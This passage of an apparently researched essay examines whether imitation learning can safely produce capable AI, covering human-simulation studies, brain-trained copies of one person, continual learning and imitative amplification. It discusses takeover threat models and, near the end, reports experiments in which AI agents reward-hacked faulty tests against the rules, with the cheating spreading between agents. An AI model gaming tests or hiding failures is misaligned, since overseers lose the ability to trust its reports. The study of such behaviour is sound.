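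People's descriptions of themselves seem to help a model much more in predicting their other self-descriptions than in predicting their decisions. Hu and colleagues found the same divide between opinions and choices in groups. Kang and colleagues suggest this is because the training text contains what people say they did or will do, but no direct record of their actions. Since people often fail to do what they intend, a model that learned from their statements will overestimate how often they follow through. This is a serious limitation for a proposal that needs its imitators to act.

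### When the rules change

These experiments all gave models familiar sorts of questions, but a workforce of imitators would constantly face new rules and incentives. Na, Zhu and colleagues tested imitation under changed rules in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (November 2026). They used a language model to turn records of people's play into short behavioural profiles, and kept the kinds of profile that best helped a second model reproduce human play. They then tested those kinds on different people playing under different rules. A score of 0 means the simulation did only as well as an uninformed guess about the outcomes, and 100 means it matched people as closely as two samples of people typically match each other.

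| Game | No profile | Best one-trait profile | Profile with every trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared pot | −1.0 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Three-way bargaining | 40.5 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| Requesting money | 12.2 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

In the shared-pot game, for example, the most useful trait was how sharply a person stops contributing after others behave badly. Including this one trait brought a simulation most of the way to the human benchmark under rules that nobody in the first group had played. General descriptions of people's backgrounds helped much less. These results are encouraging for imitation under modest distribution shift.

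The profiles did not carry over reliably from one kind of game to another. Profiles from the money-request game lowered the score in the shared-pot game to −68, far worse than using no profile. In the money-request game, each player asks for a sum and earns a bonus for, say, asking for exactly one less than the other player. When the experimenters varied the sums and bonuses, the profiles made the simulated mix of requests more accurate overall but made predictions worse for each particular set of payoffs. Those are the predictions needed to know how imitators will respond to a specific new incentive.

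### Base models compared with assistants

Most of the simulations so far used assistants, which developers have trained to be helpful after the initial training on text. The proposal is about models without that later training. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of model directly in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Their dataset, Psych-201, holds transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants see words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press a key to say whether each is real. The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to the key the person pressed.

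Base models predicted people better than the assistants made from them in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for ordinary assistants and 0.14 for reasoning models. It was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Among Qwen models, it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people. The assistants' single most likely answer was also right less often, so repetitiveness alone does not explain the difference.

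This is good evidence for Cohen and Hutter's view over Krueger's. Newer base models fit human choices better than older ones did, whereas they should fit worse if stronger imitators tended to shift from human planning towards optimal planning. The departure from human behaviour appeared when developers began training for something other than imitation. The evidence covers only short, low-stakes tasks and average performance, so a rare tendency to plan without limits could have gone undetected.

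Hu and colleagues appear to disagree, since assistants took all the top places in their benchmark and the best base model scored only 15.90. This is partly because of how they questioned the models. They took a base model's answer from the probabilities it gave each option, but asked assistants to state the percentages in words, because this worked much better for assistants than reading their probabilities. An assistant can thus do well by describing people accurately even if it would not behave like them, but a workforce of imitators has to behave like them.

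Assistant training helped most, by up to 40 points, on questions where people largely agreed. It began to hurt once the split on a yes-or-no question reached about three to one. Training that rewards the best answer teaches a model to settle on one answer, which matches people's responses only when they mostly agree.

In conversation, base models imitate people more closely than assistant models do. Kang and colleagues gave seven pairs of base and assistant models the start of a dialogue and had them write the human's next message. On three collections of online conversations, the base models' messages were close to statistically indistinguishable from people's, scoring 0.95 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The assistant models scored well below that. In one task, the simulated user had private preferences for a day out, and the other party opened by asking how they were. The person and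 the base model both replied that they were fine. The assistant model replied the same but immediately asked for places with outdoor seating that were safe from COVID.

Further training does not always have this effect. Binz and colleagues' earlier model, Centaur, published in *Nature* in 2025, is a Llama model further trained on the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. It predicted people better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks outside its training set. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which likewise improved their predictions for studies outside the training data.

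Critics of Centaur object that a good fit to people's choices does not make it a model of how people think. The transcripts include each participant's earlier answers, so a model can do well by continuing a pattern in those answers without understanding the task. Each of Hu and colleagues' questions stands alone, so a model has no earlier answers to follow. On these questions Centaur scored 8.54, above its base model but well below the 16.56 of the ordinary assistant built on the same base. Centaur's advantage was on questions where people disagree. Centaur is useful evidence that developers can improve fidelity without reinforcement learning, but it provides little evidence about fidelity in work that is nothing like a laboratory experiment.

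### Errors that would refute the safety claim

A simulated seller that uses too few different prices, or a simulated survey respondent that is wrong a quarter of the time, is a poor substitute for a person. Such errors weaken the claim that imitation can supply a useful workforce. They are weak evidence that imitation could lead to catastrophe, because being too uniform or too cautious does not bring an AI closer to taking over the world. High average scores are also weak evidence against catastrophe, because rare acts barely affect them.

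The safety claim would fail if a model trained only to imitate people showed a pattern of seriously harmful behaviour that those people do not show. A base model that writes a threat when the text leads up to one is doing what people do. A burst of nonsense in the middle of a task could cause damage, but unless it serves some end, it gives no reason to expect a takeover. It would be worrying if a base model, across many different tasks, quietly gained access it did not need, when people with the same tasks and the same access took no more than they needed.

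Judges' impressions are a bad way to test whether a model acts as people do. Kang and colleagues discuss an experiment in which judges took a GPT model for the human 70 per cent of the time, which many people reported as passing the Turing test. Judges who could not tell the difference would have chosen the model half the time. These judges could tell the two apart but usually mislabelled them, probably because the model always gave the sort of answer that people think of as human. A better test would record what base models and people do when both have real tools and an opportunity for drastic action, and look for acts that only the models commit. People commit drastic acts too rarely for an experiment of practical size to measure the rate, so researchers would have to start with lesser misdeeds that people sometimes commit.

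These proposals would also need a model that had learned only from people. Anthropic's training data, for instance, include text from other models, and the public internet contains more such text every year, some of it written by agents trained with reinforcement learning. If a base model faithfully imitates one of these agents, the fact that no human has ever taken over the world is no longer much evidence about what the model will do.

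## Learned copies of one person that keep working for years

Training an imitator on a single person is one way to keep the output of other AI systems out of its training data. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth (2025) proposes training on recordings of the person's brain as well as their actions. The result should behave like an upload, a computer copy of that person's mind, but nobody would need to scan a brain in enough detail to build one directly. The copy could run at, say, a hundred times human speed and work on hard problems such as AI alignment.

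Running a learned copy of one person for years requires much better imitation than running a workforce of short-lived copies of engineers. At 100 times human speed, a copy does 25 years of thinking in three calendar months. Over 25 years a person learns whole subjects and changes their mind about what matters. The copy has to learn and change as that person would, and nobody can check it against the original.

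### Why the training data include the brain

Wyeth offers the brain recordings as an answer to the problem that predicting a person may take more intelligence than being that person. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an alien actress, who has to be smarter than the human she plays. Wyeth thinks the argument is sound and explains it in terms of computation. Simulating someone once produces one thing they might do, but training an imitator requires the probability of what they actually did, given everything they had done before, which is harder to compute.

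Suppose a model contains a perfect simulation of a person but isn't given their state of mind. To predict what the person will do next, it could run the simulation many times, discard every run that departs from the recorded history, and count what happens next in the rest. If the history includes 20 choices that could each have gone either way, only about one run in a million matches it. A good predictor needs a much more efficient way to infer the person's state of mind, and the part of the model that does this might be smarter than the person and behave quite differently from them on new tasks.

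If the person were deterministic and the model had their exact state, a single simulation run would give the answer, so predicting the person would take no more compute than simulating them. Wyeth hopes that rich neural data would bring training close enough to this case that it would produce a simulation of the person rather than an alien predictor. A simulation should also handle new tasks well, because it would apply the same brain to them.

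Fresh recordings would make the problem too easy, though, because a model that can see the neural signals for a spoken word can read off the word without simulating anybody. Wyeth would therefore supply increasingly outdated neural data as training goes on. If the latest recording is at first a second old, then a minute, then an hour, the model has to work out more of what the brain did in between.

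Wyeth considers the biggest obstacle to be the events that affect the person after the last recording. If a colleague phones with bad news, the model can't predict the person's next email unless it receives the call as an input or predicts the call. Predicting the call means modelling the colleague and whatever upset the colleague, which requires the superhuman predictor that the neural data were meant to make unnecessary. The training environment must therefore capture everything that reaches the person, so that the model never has to predict the outside world. Wyeth doesn't know how difficult this would be. Recording someone doing mathematics alone in a room with one monitored screen would come close, but the recordings would cover very little of life.

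His argument also implies a limit on how old the recordings can be. Random events in the brain add up, so the older the recording, the less deterministic the person's behaviour is relative to what the model has been given. Experiments could measure how quickly this happens. If neural data more than a few seconds old did not improve predictions made from past behaviour, there would be almost no range of recording ages over which the method could work, which would refute the proposal in its present form.

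Wyeth also wants developers to train the copy from scratch rather than adapt an existing language model, so that it probably won't start out much smarter than the person even if the other precautions fail. This is sensible, but it would leave developers with much less training data. An active speaker produces about 10 million tokens of speech a year, so 30 years would yield 300 million, while large language models train on trillions. The neural recordings would have to make up most of the difference. Wyeth also doesn't share Cohen and Hutter's general confidence in imitation. He suspects that imitation with very large networks is unsafe by default, and claims only that some safe way of doing it should exist.

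### Whether the copy would stay loyal

Even a perfect copy is a second individual with its own interests. Wyeth distinguishes two claims about how it would treat the original. *Weak upload sufficiency* is the claim that a typical copy cares at least a little about its original. If such a copy gained control of the world, it would protect the original and would not want any improved version of itself to kill her. *Strong upload sufficiency* is the claim that near-perfect alignment is possible, to the point that the copy acts purely on what the original wanted before the copying.

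He is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong claim is roughly true of some people. Both claims assume the copies are treated decently. Torture could probably turn almost any copy against its original, and running a copy 10,000 times faster than everything around it might drive it insane.

The strong claim may also become false over time. Wyeth expects a copy made once to drift from the original person, so it would have to keep studying her just to know what she now wants. One reader of the proposal objected that his own values had changed in ten years and that a faster copy's would change sooner. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the ways their values change. The reader thought this endorsement was mostly an illusion, because people judge the change by the values they ended up with. An experiment could avoid this problem by having people write down, before they are copied,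 which changes they would accept and which they would regard as corruption.

Another reader pointed out that a faithful copy of a manipulative executive would be a dangerous AI, however well aligned it was with the executive. In reply, Wyeth proposes copying more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, and relying on the rest to restrain the few who turn out badly, as people do now. Whether that would work is a political question, so measuring the copies' fidelity can't confirm it.

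### Years of learning with fixed weights

The most serious objection concerns *continual learning*, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current AI systems lack it. A language model, for example, normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that imitation cannot produce continual learning.

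His argument starts from the fact that a person's brain changes as it learns. He compares this to AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go by playing millions of games against itself and adjusting its weights. Someone who spends 20 years in a career also develops new ways of thinking that build on one another, including some that nobody had before.

After training, developers freeze an imitator's weights, and only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading its input, still change. To match its demonstrator five years later, it would have to reproduce in those activations the effect of five years of changes to a brain. Byrnes accepts that activations can mimic a few steps of weight updating, so a fixed model might keep up with a person for a minute, but he thinks keeping up for years this way is hopeless.

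An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could avoid the difficulty by searching every possible program for the one that matches the person's own learning process, then running it. But a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can only represent what its fixed layers can compute, and Byrnes doesn't expect that to include a second, quite different learning algorithm running for millions of steps. He thinks the only practical way to find out where a large learning algorithm ends up is to run it and let it change its own weights, which is no longer imitation learning.

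On this account, an imitator could give a good imitation of someone as they are today. It could also imitate that person after a month of studying introductory category theory, since many people who know the subject contributed to its training data. But it could not imitate the work that person might do over years to create a field that doesn't exist yet.

Byrnes put the disagreement to Wyeth as a claim about chess. AlphaZero would train itself from nothing to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and stop. The claim was that a transformer trained on records of that whole process, then frozen, could continue improving to 3500. (A player rated 1,000 points below an opponent can expect to score about 3 points in 1,000 games.) Byrnes felt strongly that this would fail. Wyeth at first called the claim certainly false, but changed his answer once he understood that it covered future imitation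 learners as well as current ones. He thought future ones could do it if they had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero does.

### Notes, longer contexts and retraining

In Byrnes's favourite illustration, developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from the training data, train a language model from scratch, and then put linear algebra textbooks into its context, the text it can read while answering. He predicts that the model couldn't answer tricky questions that the books don't answer, or take the subject any further.

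He thinks the trouble is that the concepts depend on one another. To understand a sentence about eigenvectors, a reader must understand matrix multiplication, and to understand that, she must know what a matrix is. A transformer handles each new token in a single pass through its layers, and the number of layers limits how many ideas it can build on one another in that pass. A student with the same books also starts out confused, but after a few weeks her brain has changed, and she easily understands the sentence that baffled her.

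One reply is that the model can take notes. For example, it could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and read it on later passes, so the number of steps it can take in sequence has no fixed limit. Byrnes answers that the notes are only more text, and he doubts that they can explain eigenvectors to this model in one pass if no textbook can.

The reply defeats the strict version of his argument, because a model that writes and rereads can in principle carry out any computation. That leaves the empirical claim that no model will learn to write notes good enough to replace changes to its weights. Defenders of notes suggest that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write them. They may be right, but a plan that relies on pure imitation for safety can't use reinforcement learning.

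Longer contexts are a weaker reply because they only let a model retain more information, and Byrnes's objection is that the model can't turn that information into understanding. Performance on long tasks doesn't settle the question. Another critic remarked that Byrnes's reasoning, applied ten years ago, would have ruled out the eight-hour programming jobs that models now complete. Byrnes responded that a model that has read billions of lines of code may not need to learn anything during those eight hours.

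Developers could also let the weights change. A copy might work from its context for a few months. Developers would then train it on only its successful work and start the next period. Some researchers have built networks that convert a document into a small set of weight changes without the usual slow training. Byrnes agrees that retraining a model on its own output is genuine continual learning, but he doubts that it would get far.

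He replies that such updates are no longer imitation, so Cohen and Hutter's safety argument doesn't cover them. He gives the example of a program that learns Pac-Man from people who are all kind to the ghosts. If developers then let it keep improving by maximising its score, it will soon stop being kind to the ghosts.

Wyeth answers that the copy could update its weights during use, through a process that developers had trained to imitate how people learn. They would write down a broad family of learning algorithms and use recordings to find the one that changes as the person does. Byrnes conceded that this could work in principle if the family contained something close to human learning, but he thinks that in practice such a system would require reverse-engineering the brain.

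The answer keeps the proposal logically coherent, but the data it needs would be very hard to get. A year of recording one person contains only one example of a year's learning. A thousand examples would take a thousand person-years of recordings, presumably with neural data, and one person could supply a few dozen at most. Developers would probably have to learn how people in general learn and then adjust the result to one person, which would lose some of the individual fidelity that was the reason for copying one person. Shorter stretches of learning are much easier to collect, so the proposal depends heavily on whether a rule that fits weeks of learning also fits decades.

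### How to test whether a copy can learn

Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes described it. Linear algebra would be an awkward choice because it is used throughout physics, statistics and computing, and a filter thorough enough to remove it would damage the model in other ways. A small, fairly isolated branch of mathematics would be better, or a field developed after the training data ended.

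The experimenters would give the same textbooks to human students and to two copies of a model. Both copies would have unlimited room for notes, but one would keep its weights fixed while the other also trained on the books. The experimenters would then set problems that require combining the books' new ideas in ways the books don't. If the fixed model did as well as the students and went on to prove useful new results, Byrnes's objection would be seriously weakened. If it failed where the retrained copy succeeded, a long-lived imitator would need weight updates, and its safety would depend on what drove those updates. If both copies failed, the experiment would reveal little about fixed weights, because the model may have been too weak.

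The chess claim is easier to test, though the results are easy to misread. Some researchers have trained transformers on the learning histories of other agents and concluded that the transformers had learned how to learn. Byrnes objects that a student who wins quickly after watching a teacher may only have picked up the teacher's strategy. To rule this out, experimenters should cut off the histories well before the teacher reaches its best level and require the student to become clearly better than anything it was shown.

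Neither experiment involves a particular person. Testing a copy of one person would require the copy and its demonstrator to study the same unfamiliar subject separately for several weeks and then take the same tests. Their scores matter less than whether they misunderstand the same points, find the same problems interesting and reach the same opinions on disputed questions. Useful controls would be a copy frozen on the first day and other people who took the same course. If the learning copy ended up no more similar to its demonstrator than a classmate did, it would have learned the subject, but not as that person would.

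This comparison has no proper noise ceiling, because a person can't learn a subject for the first time twice, and so nobody knows how much two runs of the same human life would differ. A difference between the copy and the demonstrator after six weeks could be a failure of imitation or the ordinary effect of chance. Running several identical copies through the same six weeks would at least show how much chance affects the copies.

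### Drift over long runs

Small changes in values can add up to large ones, especially if they go in the same direction. Suppose a copy's position on some 100-point scale of values moves by half a point a week. If every step goes the same way, it moves 26 points in a year. If each step is equally likely to go either way, it typically ends up about 3.6 points from where it started. A copy running at a hundred times human speed would take 5,200 of these weekly steps in a calendar year, and even random steps would typically move it about 36 points.

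An experiment to test for drift should run many identical copies of one person for a long time and question both the copies and the person at regular intervals. If the copies drifted in random directions, that would only weaken the proposal, because developers could reset the copies often or average across them. A shared drift away from the person would refute it, unless regular contact with the person corrected the copies. The experimenters should also record what the copies do when a choice requires them to give something up, because current simulations predict people's statements better than their decisions.

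The closest recent evidence concerns daily routines. For *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026), Cheng, Yang and colleagues filmed a shared office for 43 hours over one working week. Five people were there often enough to simulate, for about four days each. The researchers sorted their behaviour into six activities, such as using a computer, talking and having a meal, and then had language models play them through eight-hour days in a simulated version of the office.

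They tried six ways of telling a model whom to simulate. Two used statistics from the person's recorded days, such as how often a conversation follows computer work and how long each activity lasts. The table gives averages over three models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The first column of numbers is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the simulated and real people divide their time identically. The last column applies the same measure to pairs of days from one person, so a higher figure means the days vary more.

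| What the simulation used | Error in use of time | Activity switches per day, compared with the real person | Variation between days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and pronouns only | 0.21 | 13.0 fewer | 0.058 |
| Description the person wrote | 0.24 | 10.8 fewer | 0.043 |
| Description inferred from recordings | 0.19 | 15.0 fewer | 0.064 |
| Two recorded days as examples | 0.22 | 13.4 fewer | 0.044 |
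| Statistics of the person's days | 0.010 | 38.0 more | 0.018 |
| Statistics plus the model's own planning | 0.010 | 32.3 more | 0.026 |
| The real people | 0 | 26.7 in total | 0.097 |

People's descriptions of themselves helped little. The model given one made a slightly larger error in the use of time than the model given only a name and pronouns, though with five people a gap that small is not meaningful. With the statistics, the totals matched almost exactly, but the model's day was split into more than twice as many pieces as the real one. In the version that used statistics alone, the language model did not choose the next activity, so that version's good score on the use of time reflects very little understanding of the person.

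Every method made each person's days too similar. The real people varied about one and a half times as much from day to day as the most varied simulation, and more than five times as much as the least varied. Errors were also smaller when Cheng and colleagues averaged everyone together before comparing, so a simulated office can look realistic as a whole even when the simulation of each occupant is inaccurate. They cite a related study by Chen and colleagues (2026), in which simulated long records of people's digital activity converged on an "average person" with an unrealistically positive slant.

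Convergence on an average person is the kind of shared shift that would most damage a copy of one individual. The evidence for it so far comes from models that were following prompts, whereas Wyeth's copy would be trained on the person from the start. Cheng and colleagues' simulations also lasted only one working day at a time, and their cameras recorded what people did but not why. The result weakens any plan to make a lasting copy by describing someone to an existing language model, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a trained copy's values would remain stable over years.

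### New mathematics and what imitation alone can do

Byrnes claims more broadly that language models use the concepts in their training data very well but are bad at inventing new ones and building on them. Mathematics looked like good evidence for this because, by his reading, mathematicians agreed that models had achieved impressive things without contributing new conceptual frameworks.

The results of autumn 2026 make that claim harder to defend. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, by an internal system, that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. The question of whether smooth three-dimensional flow can break down had been open for about 90 years. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents reached the solution about 88 hours after the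 first of them started. Another model then spent 17 hours turning it into a proof that a computer could check. A month later, OpenAI released 722 papers of results from its internal model, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

It is now clear that language models do more than rearrange what people already know, but this is weaker evidence against Byrnes's argument that they can't spend years building a field and then work inside it. OpenAI reports in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that a result used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most intensive consumer service. A system that can settle an open question with that much computing may never have to do the years of learning Byrnes describes.

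The papers themselves could provide better evidence. Mathematicians could look for a definition or method that the model introduced in one paper and then relied on in a long series of others, while the model's weights stayed unchanged. Such a series would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view. Hundreds of separate proofs built from existing tools would be compatible with his view, but they would suggest that the limitation is less important than he thinks.

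Whether the results favour imitation depends on how OpenAI trained the model. Its October announcement describes the computing cost, the machine-checked proofs and summaries of the model's reasoning, but not the training. The indirect evidence points to reinforcement learning. When an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei credited advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and in using more computing power when answering, according to a statement reproduced by Willison. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning for GPT-6 Astra, so it would be surprising if it had dropped the method for its best mathematical model.

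There is also a dispute about whether the model had access to related unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In the statement Willison quotes, Buckmaster says he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. If the drafts were in the training data, the Navier–Stokes proof would be weaker evidence of invention, though the hundreds of other results would still need explaining.

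The autumn results are therefore very poor evidence about what imitation can do without help, though they are good evidence about what language models can do. A direct comparison would give OpenAI's base model the same problems, the same proof checker and a large amount of computing power. Suppose the finished model found a valid proof in one attempt out of ten, and the base model in one out of 10,000. Imitation could then do the work, but it would need a thousand times as many attempts. If the base model and newer base models never solved any problem in a whole class, however many attempts they had, the claim that pure imitation is capable enough would fail for that class.

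Wyeth already expects his approach to lose an unrestricted race against other kinds of AI. He thinks a large pretrained model with reinforcement learning on top will almost certainly use computing power better than a faithful copy of a human brain, and he guesses the gap is worse than a constant factor. His plan is for a world that has paused the more dangerous kinds of AI, where copies only have to outperform the unaided people who would otherwise do the research. Without a pause, the copies would have to work out how to improve themselves while keeping their values, a problem Wyeth considers very hard and has not solved.

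## Imitative amplification: a model trained to imitate a person who consults the model

Imitative amplification tries to build very capable systems out of short stretches of thought. A person answers questions with a model's help, and developers train the model to imitate the two working together. A copy of a person that only has to think for a few minutes doesn't need to learn for years, and its values have little time to drift. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, devised the general approach.

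### The procedure

Hubinger uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering a question with access to a model M. Developers train M to give the same answer as Amp(M) without the person's help. The person then consults the improved M, so Amp(M) also improves, and developers train M to match the new answers.

Take the question of which of two tram designs costs less to build per yearly passenger, and suppose the person has time for only one small step per question. At first the model is useless, so she can answer only very simple questions, such as what design A will cost (£400 million) and how many people will use it in a year (20 million). The model learns to answer these as she does. In the first round of amplification, she is asked what A costs per yearly passenger. She asks the model for the two figures and divides the cost by the number of passengers to get £20. The model trains on her answers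 to many such questions until it can answer them in one step.

In the second round, she gets the original question. She asks the model for the cost per passenger of each design, gets £20 for A and £30 for B, and answers A. After training on this round, the model can compare tram designs without her. The whole task takes seven small steps (four look-ups, two divisions and one comparison), and she never did more than one of them per question.

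Every further round adds a level to this tree. With perfect training, the process would end at HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which a person consults people who consult more people, and so on without end. Hubinger notes that reaching HCH would take infinite data, model size and training time, so it describes only the direction of training. His case for its safety is that it consists entirely of people, whom developers can choose and tell how to work.

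Even so, large groups of people do things that no sensible member would have decided on. Ideas might spread through the tree because they are catchy rather than true. People following simple rules could also together carry out any computer program, including a dangerous one, without anyone understanding it. Developers can forbid this, but forbidding it may also stop the tree from solving the hardest problems.

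The training loop works, at least on toy problems. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained small transformers on five of them. In one, the model is given a rule that shuffles 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. A question about 20 shuffles can be split into two, first finding where the item is after ten and then where ten more would move it. A hand-written program stood in for the person, and a second model learned to predict the program's steps so that the researchers rarely had to run it. The program answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The amplified models learned almost as fast as models trained on correct answers.

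This shows that the loop can stay stable when nobody supplies the final answers. But the program always split questions correctly, and Christiano and colleagues say their experiments don't show whether people can do the same with real problems. The full proposal depends on three conditions, any of which could fail while the others hold: hard questions must split into parts that a person can handle, M must imitate Amp(M) faithfully in every round, and M must have no goal beyond matching its target.

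### Splitting hard questions

The research organisation Ought studied this way of dividing up thought, which it called *factored cognition*, by testing it on people. In one experiment (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then backed the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim counted as true only if every step passed.

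| Argument shown | Accuracy | Share of true claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| Claim and quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 69% | 42% | 91% |

The improvement is modest, and Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data. With other reasonable pass marks, accuracy in the last row falls to between 55 and 67 per cent. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the results don't show that two levels of argument are better than one.

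The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which suggests teenagers. Someone who read the whole review would realise that they were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered through the text and no short quotation could convey it. Critics of factored cognition expect this sort of failure. Ought thought that larger trees would fix much of it. Its trees had about four steps on average, so the experiment is weak evidence about trees with a thousand steps. Unlike in amplification, the judges also could not ask their own questions.

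Language models also do worse when they work in isolation. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison in which a Claude model answered 86.0 per cent of questions correctly when it reasoned step by step, and 85.6 per cent when it wrote out sub-questions and answered them in a single context. When each sub-question went to a fresh context, accuracy fell to 81.8 per cent. *The Decomposition Tax* itself reports losses of up to 40 points where one call passes its work to another. However, the best arrangement in its tests also used separate calls and gave them the original material again. The losses therefore seem to come from the information each call lacks rather than from dividing the work.

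So developers have a reason to let every copy see the source material, but doing so is also a safety risk. A long document has more room for a manipulative argument or other input that corrupts its reader. Restricting copies to short messages is a natural defence, but it deprives them of context, as happened to Ought's judges. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues more generally in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that Christiano's answer to one difficulty tends to make another worse, and he doesn't see any single set-up in which the whole scheme works.

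Keeping everything in one context can reduce accuracy too. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) took graduate-level science questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts and put several into one prompt. With ten questions in the prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. A tree that gives each question its own copy of the model avoids this loss.

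Someone also has to choose the sub-questions. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), human inspectors judged 103 of 120 decompositions (86 per cent) by Qwen2.5-72B to be valid. At that rate, if mistakes were independent, a question and its three sub-questions would all be split validly only 54 per cent of the time. Newer models probably split questions better. The paper's finding that decomposition doesn't fix knowledge gaps is a harder problem, because splitting a question doesn't supply a fact that nobody in the tree knows.

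Christiano and colleagues point out that decomposition doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of the model together do 10 per cent better than one, Amp(M) is still a better target than M, and training can continue. Hubinger worries that people solve some problems by flashes of insight, which a tree might never reproduce. If every attempt to decompose an important class of problems failed, imitative amplification would not work as a route to advanced AI. Testers would have to specify in advance the problems, the number of calls and the time allowed for each answer.

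### How errors add up

Even if questions split neatly into sub-questions, the answers have to be right. A tree in which every question has three sub-questions, with six levels below the root, contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,093 answers. If each is wrong with probability 0.001, independently of the others, and any error spoils the final answer, that answer is right with probability 0.999 to the power 1,093, or about 33 per cent. At an error rate of 0.01, the probability is about one in 59,000. Small per-step errors accumulate in the same way over a long task, but here the number of steps triples with every level.

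The assumption that any error spoils the result is pessimistic, since the person might notice that a sub-answer is wrong and get it corrected. Suppose her own step fails with probability 0.01, and a wrong sub-answer gets past her with probability s. If e is the error rate one level down, the rate at her level is roughly 0.01 + 3s × e. If she misses everything, the rate about triples at each level until nearly every answer is wrong. If she catches nine wrong sub-answers in ten, it settles at 0.01/(1 − 0.3), or 1.4 per cent, however deep the tree is. Errors keep growing with depth unless people catch more than two thirds of wrong sub-answers. The share they catch would be one of the most useful numbers to have about the proposal, and experimenters could measure it easily by planting wrong sub-answers and counting how many get through.

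Developers can also ask three copies every question and take the majority answer. An error rate of 0.01 then falls to about 0.0003, and the whole tree is right about 72 per cent of the time. This works only if the copies err independently, which is unlikely when they have identical weights. Suppose a tenth of the errors come from questions that every copy gets wrong. Three-way voting then gets the whole tree right only about 26 per cent of the time. Adding voters helps a little, but no number of them can raise the figure above 33 per cent, because the shared errors remain at 0.001 per answer.

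Christiano's reply is *reliability amplification*, which combines several usually trustworthy copies into a more trustworthy group. Simple majority voting doesn't suit open-ended questions, because three good copies may give three different good answers. Instead, three copies talk for a while, each proposes an action, and they vote on which proposals they approve of. The system then picks at random among the most approved. If one copy in a hundred is bad, two or more of the three will be bad only about three times in 10,000. When just one is bad, the procedure lowers the risk as long as the two good copies recognise good proposals better than chance, and repeating it lowers the risk further.

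When a task has many steps, the copies must also agree on a plan that any of them could continue. Otherwise, choosing one copy's first step means depending on that copy for the rest. A bad copy must not be much cleverer than the good ones, because it could then push the group towards harm that they fail to foresee. Copies that spend time arguing have less time for the question, so the gain in reliability has to be worth the lost ability. Christiano thought this plausible but far from certain, and accepted that cascading failures could be fatal to the approach if reliability amplification worked badly.

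He also distinguishes random failures from failures caused by the situation. In *universality and security amplification*, he imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Another copy of him is very unlikely to feel it on the same day, so a group of copies can contain it. But some situations might make many copies go wrong together, and voting can't correct that.

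*Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* describes a system called MAKER, which completed a million steps without an error by taking votes among independent samples. But a program could verify the answer to each step, and most questions people would want to ask HCH don't have answers that can be checked this way.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Recent experiments show how badly independence can fail. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade agents from tailoring their code to the tests and required them to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw only honest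 work, 4 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted.

Majority voting would make this worse. If three voters each cheat 4 per cent of the time, the majority cheats in about one vote in 200, but if they each cheat 94 per cent of the time, the majority cheats in 99 votes in 100.

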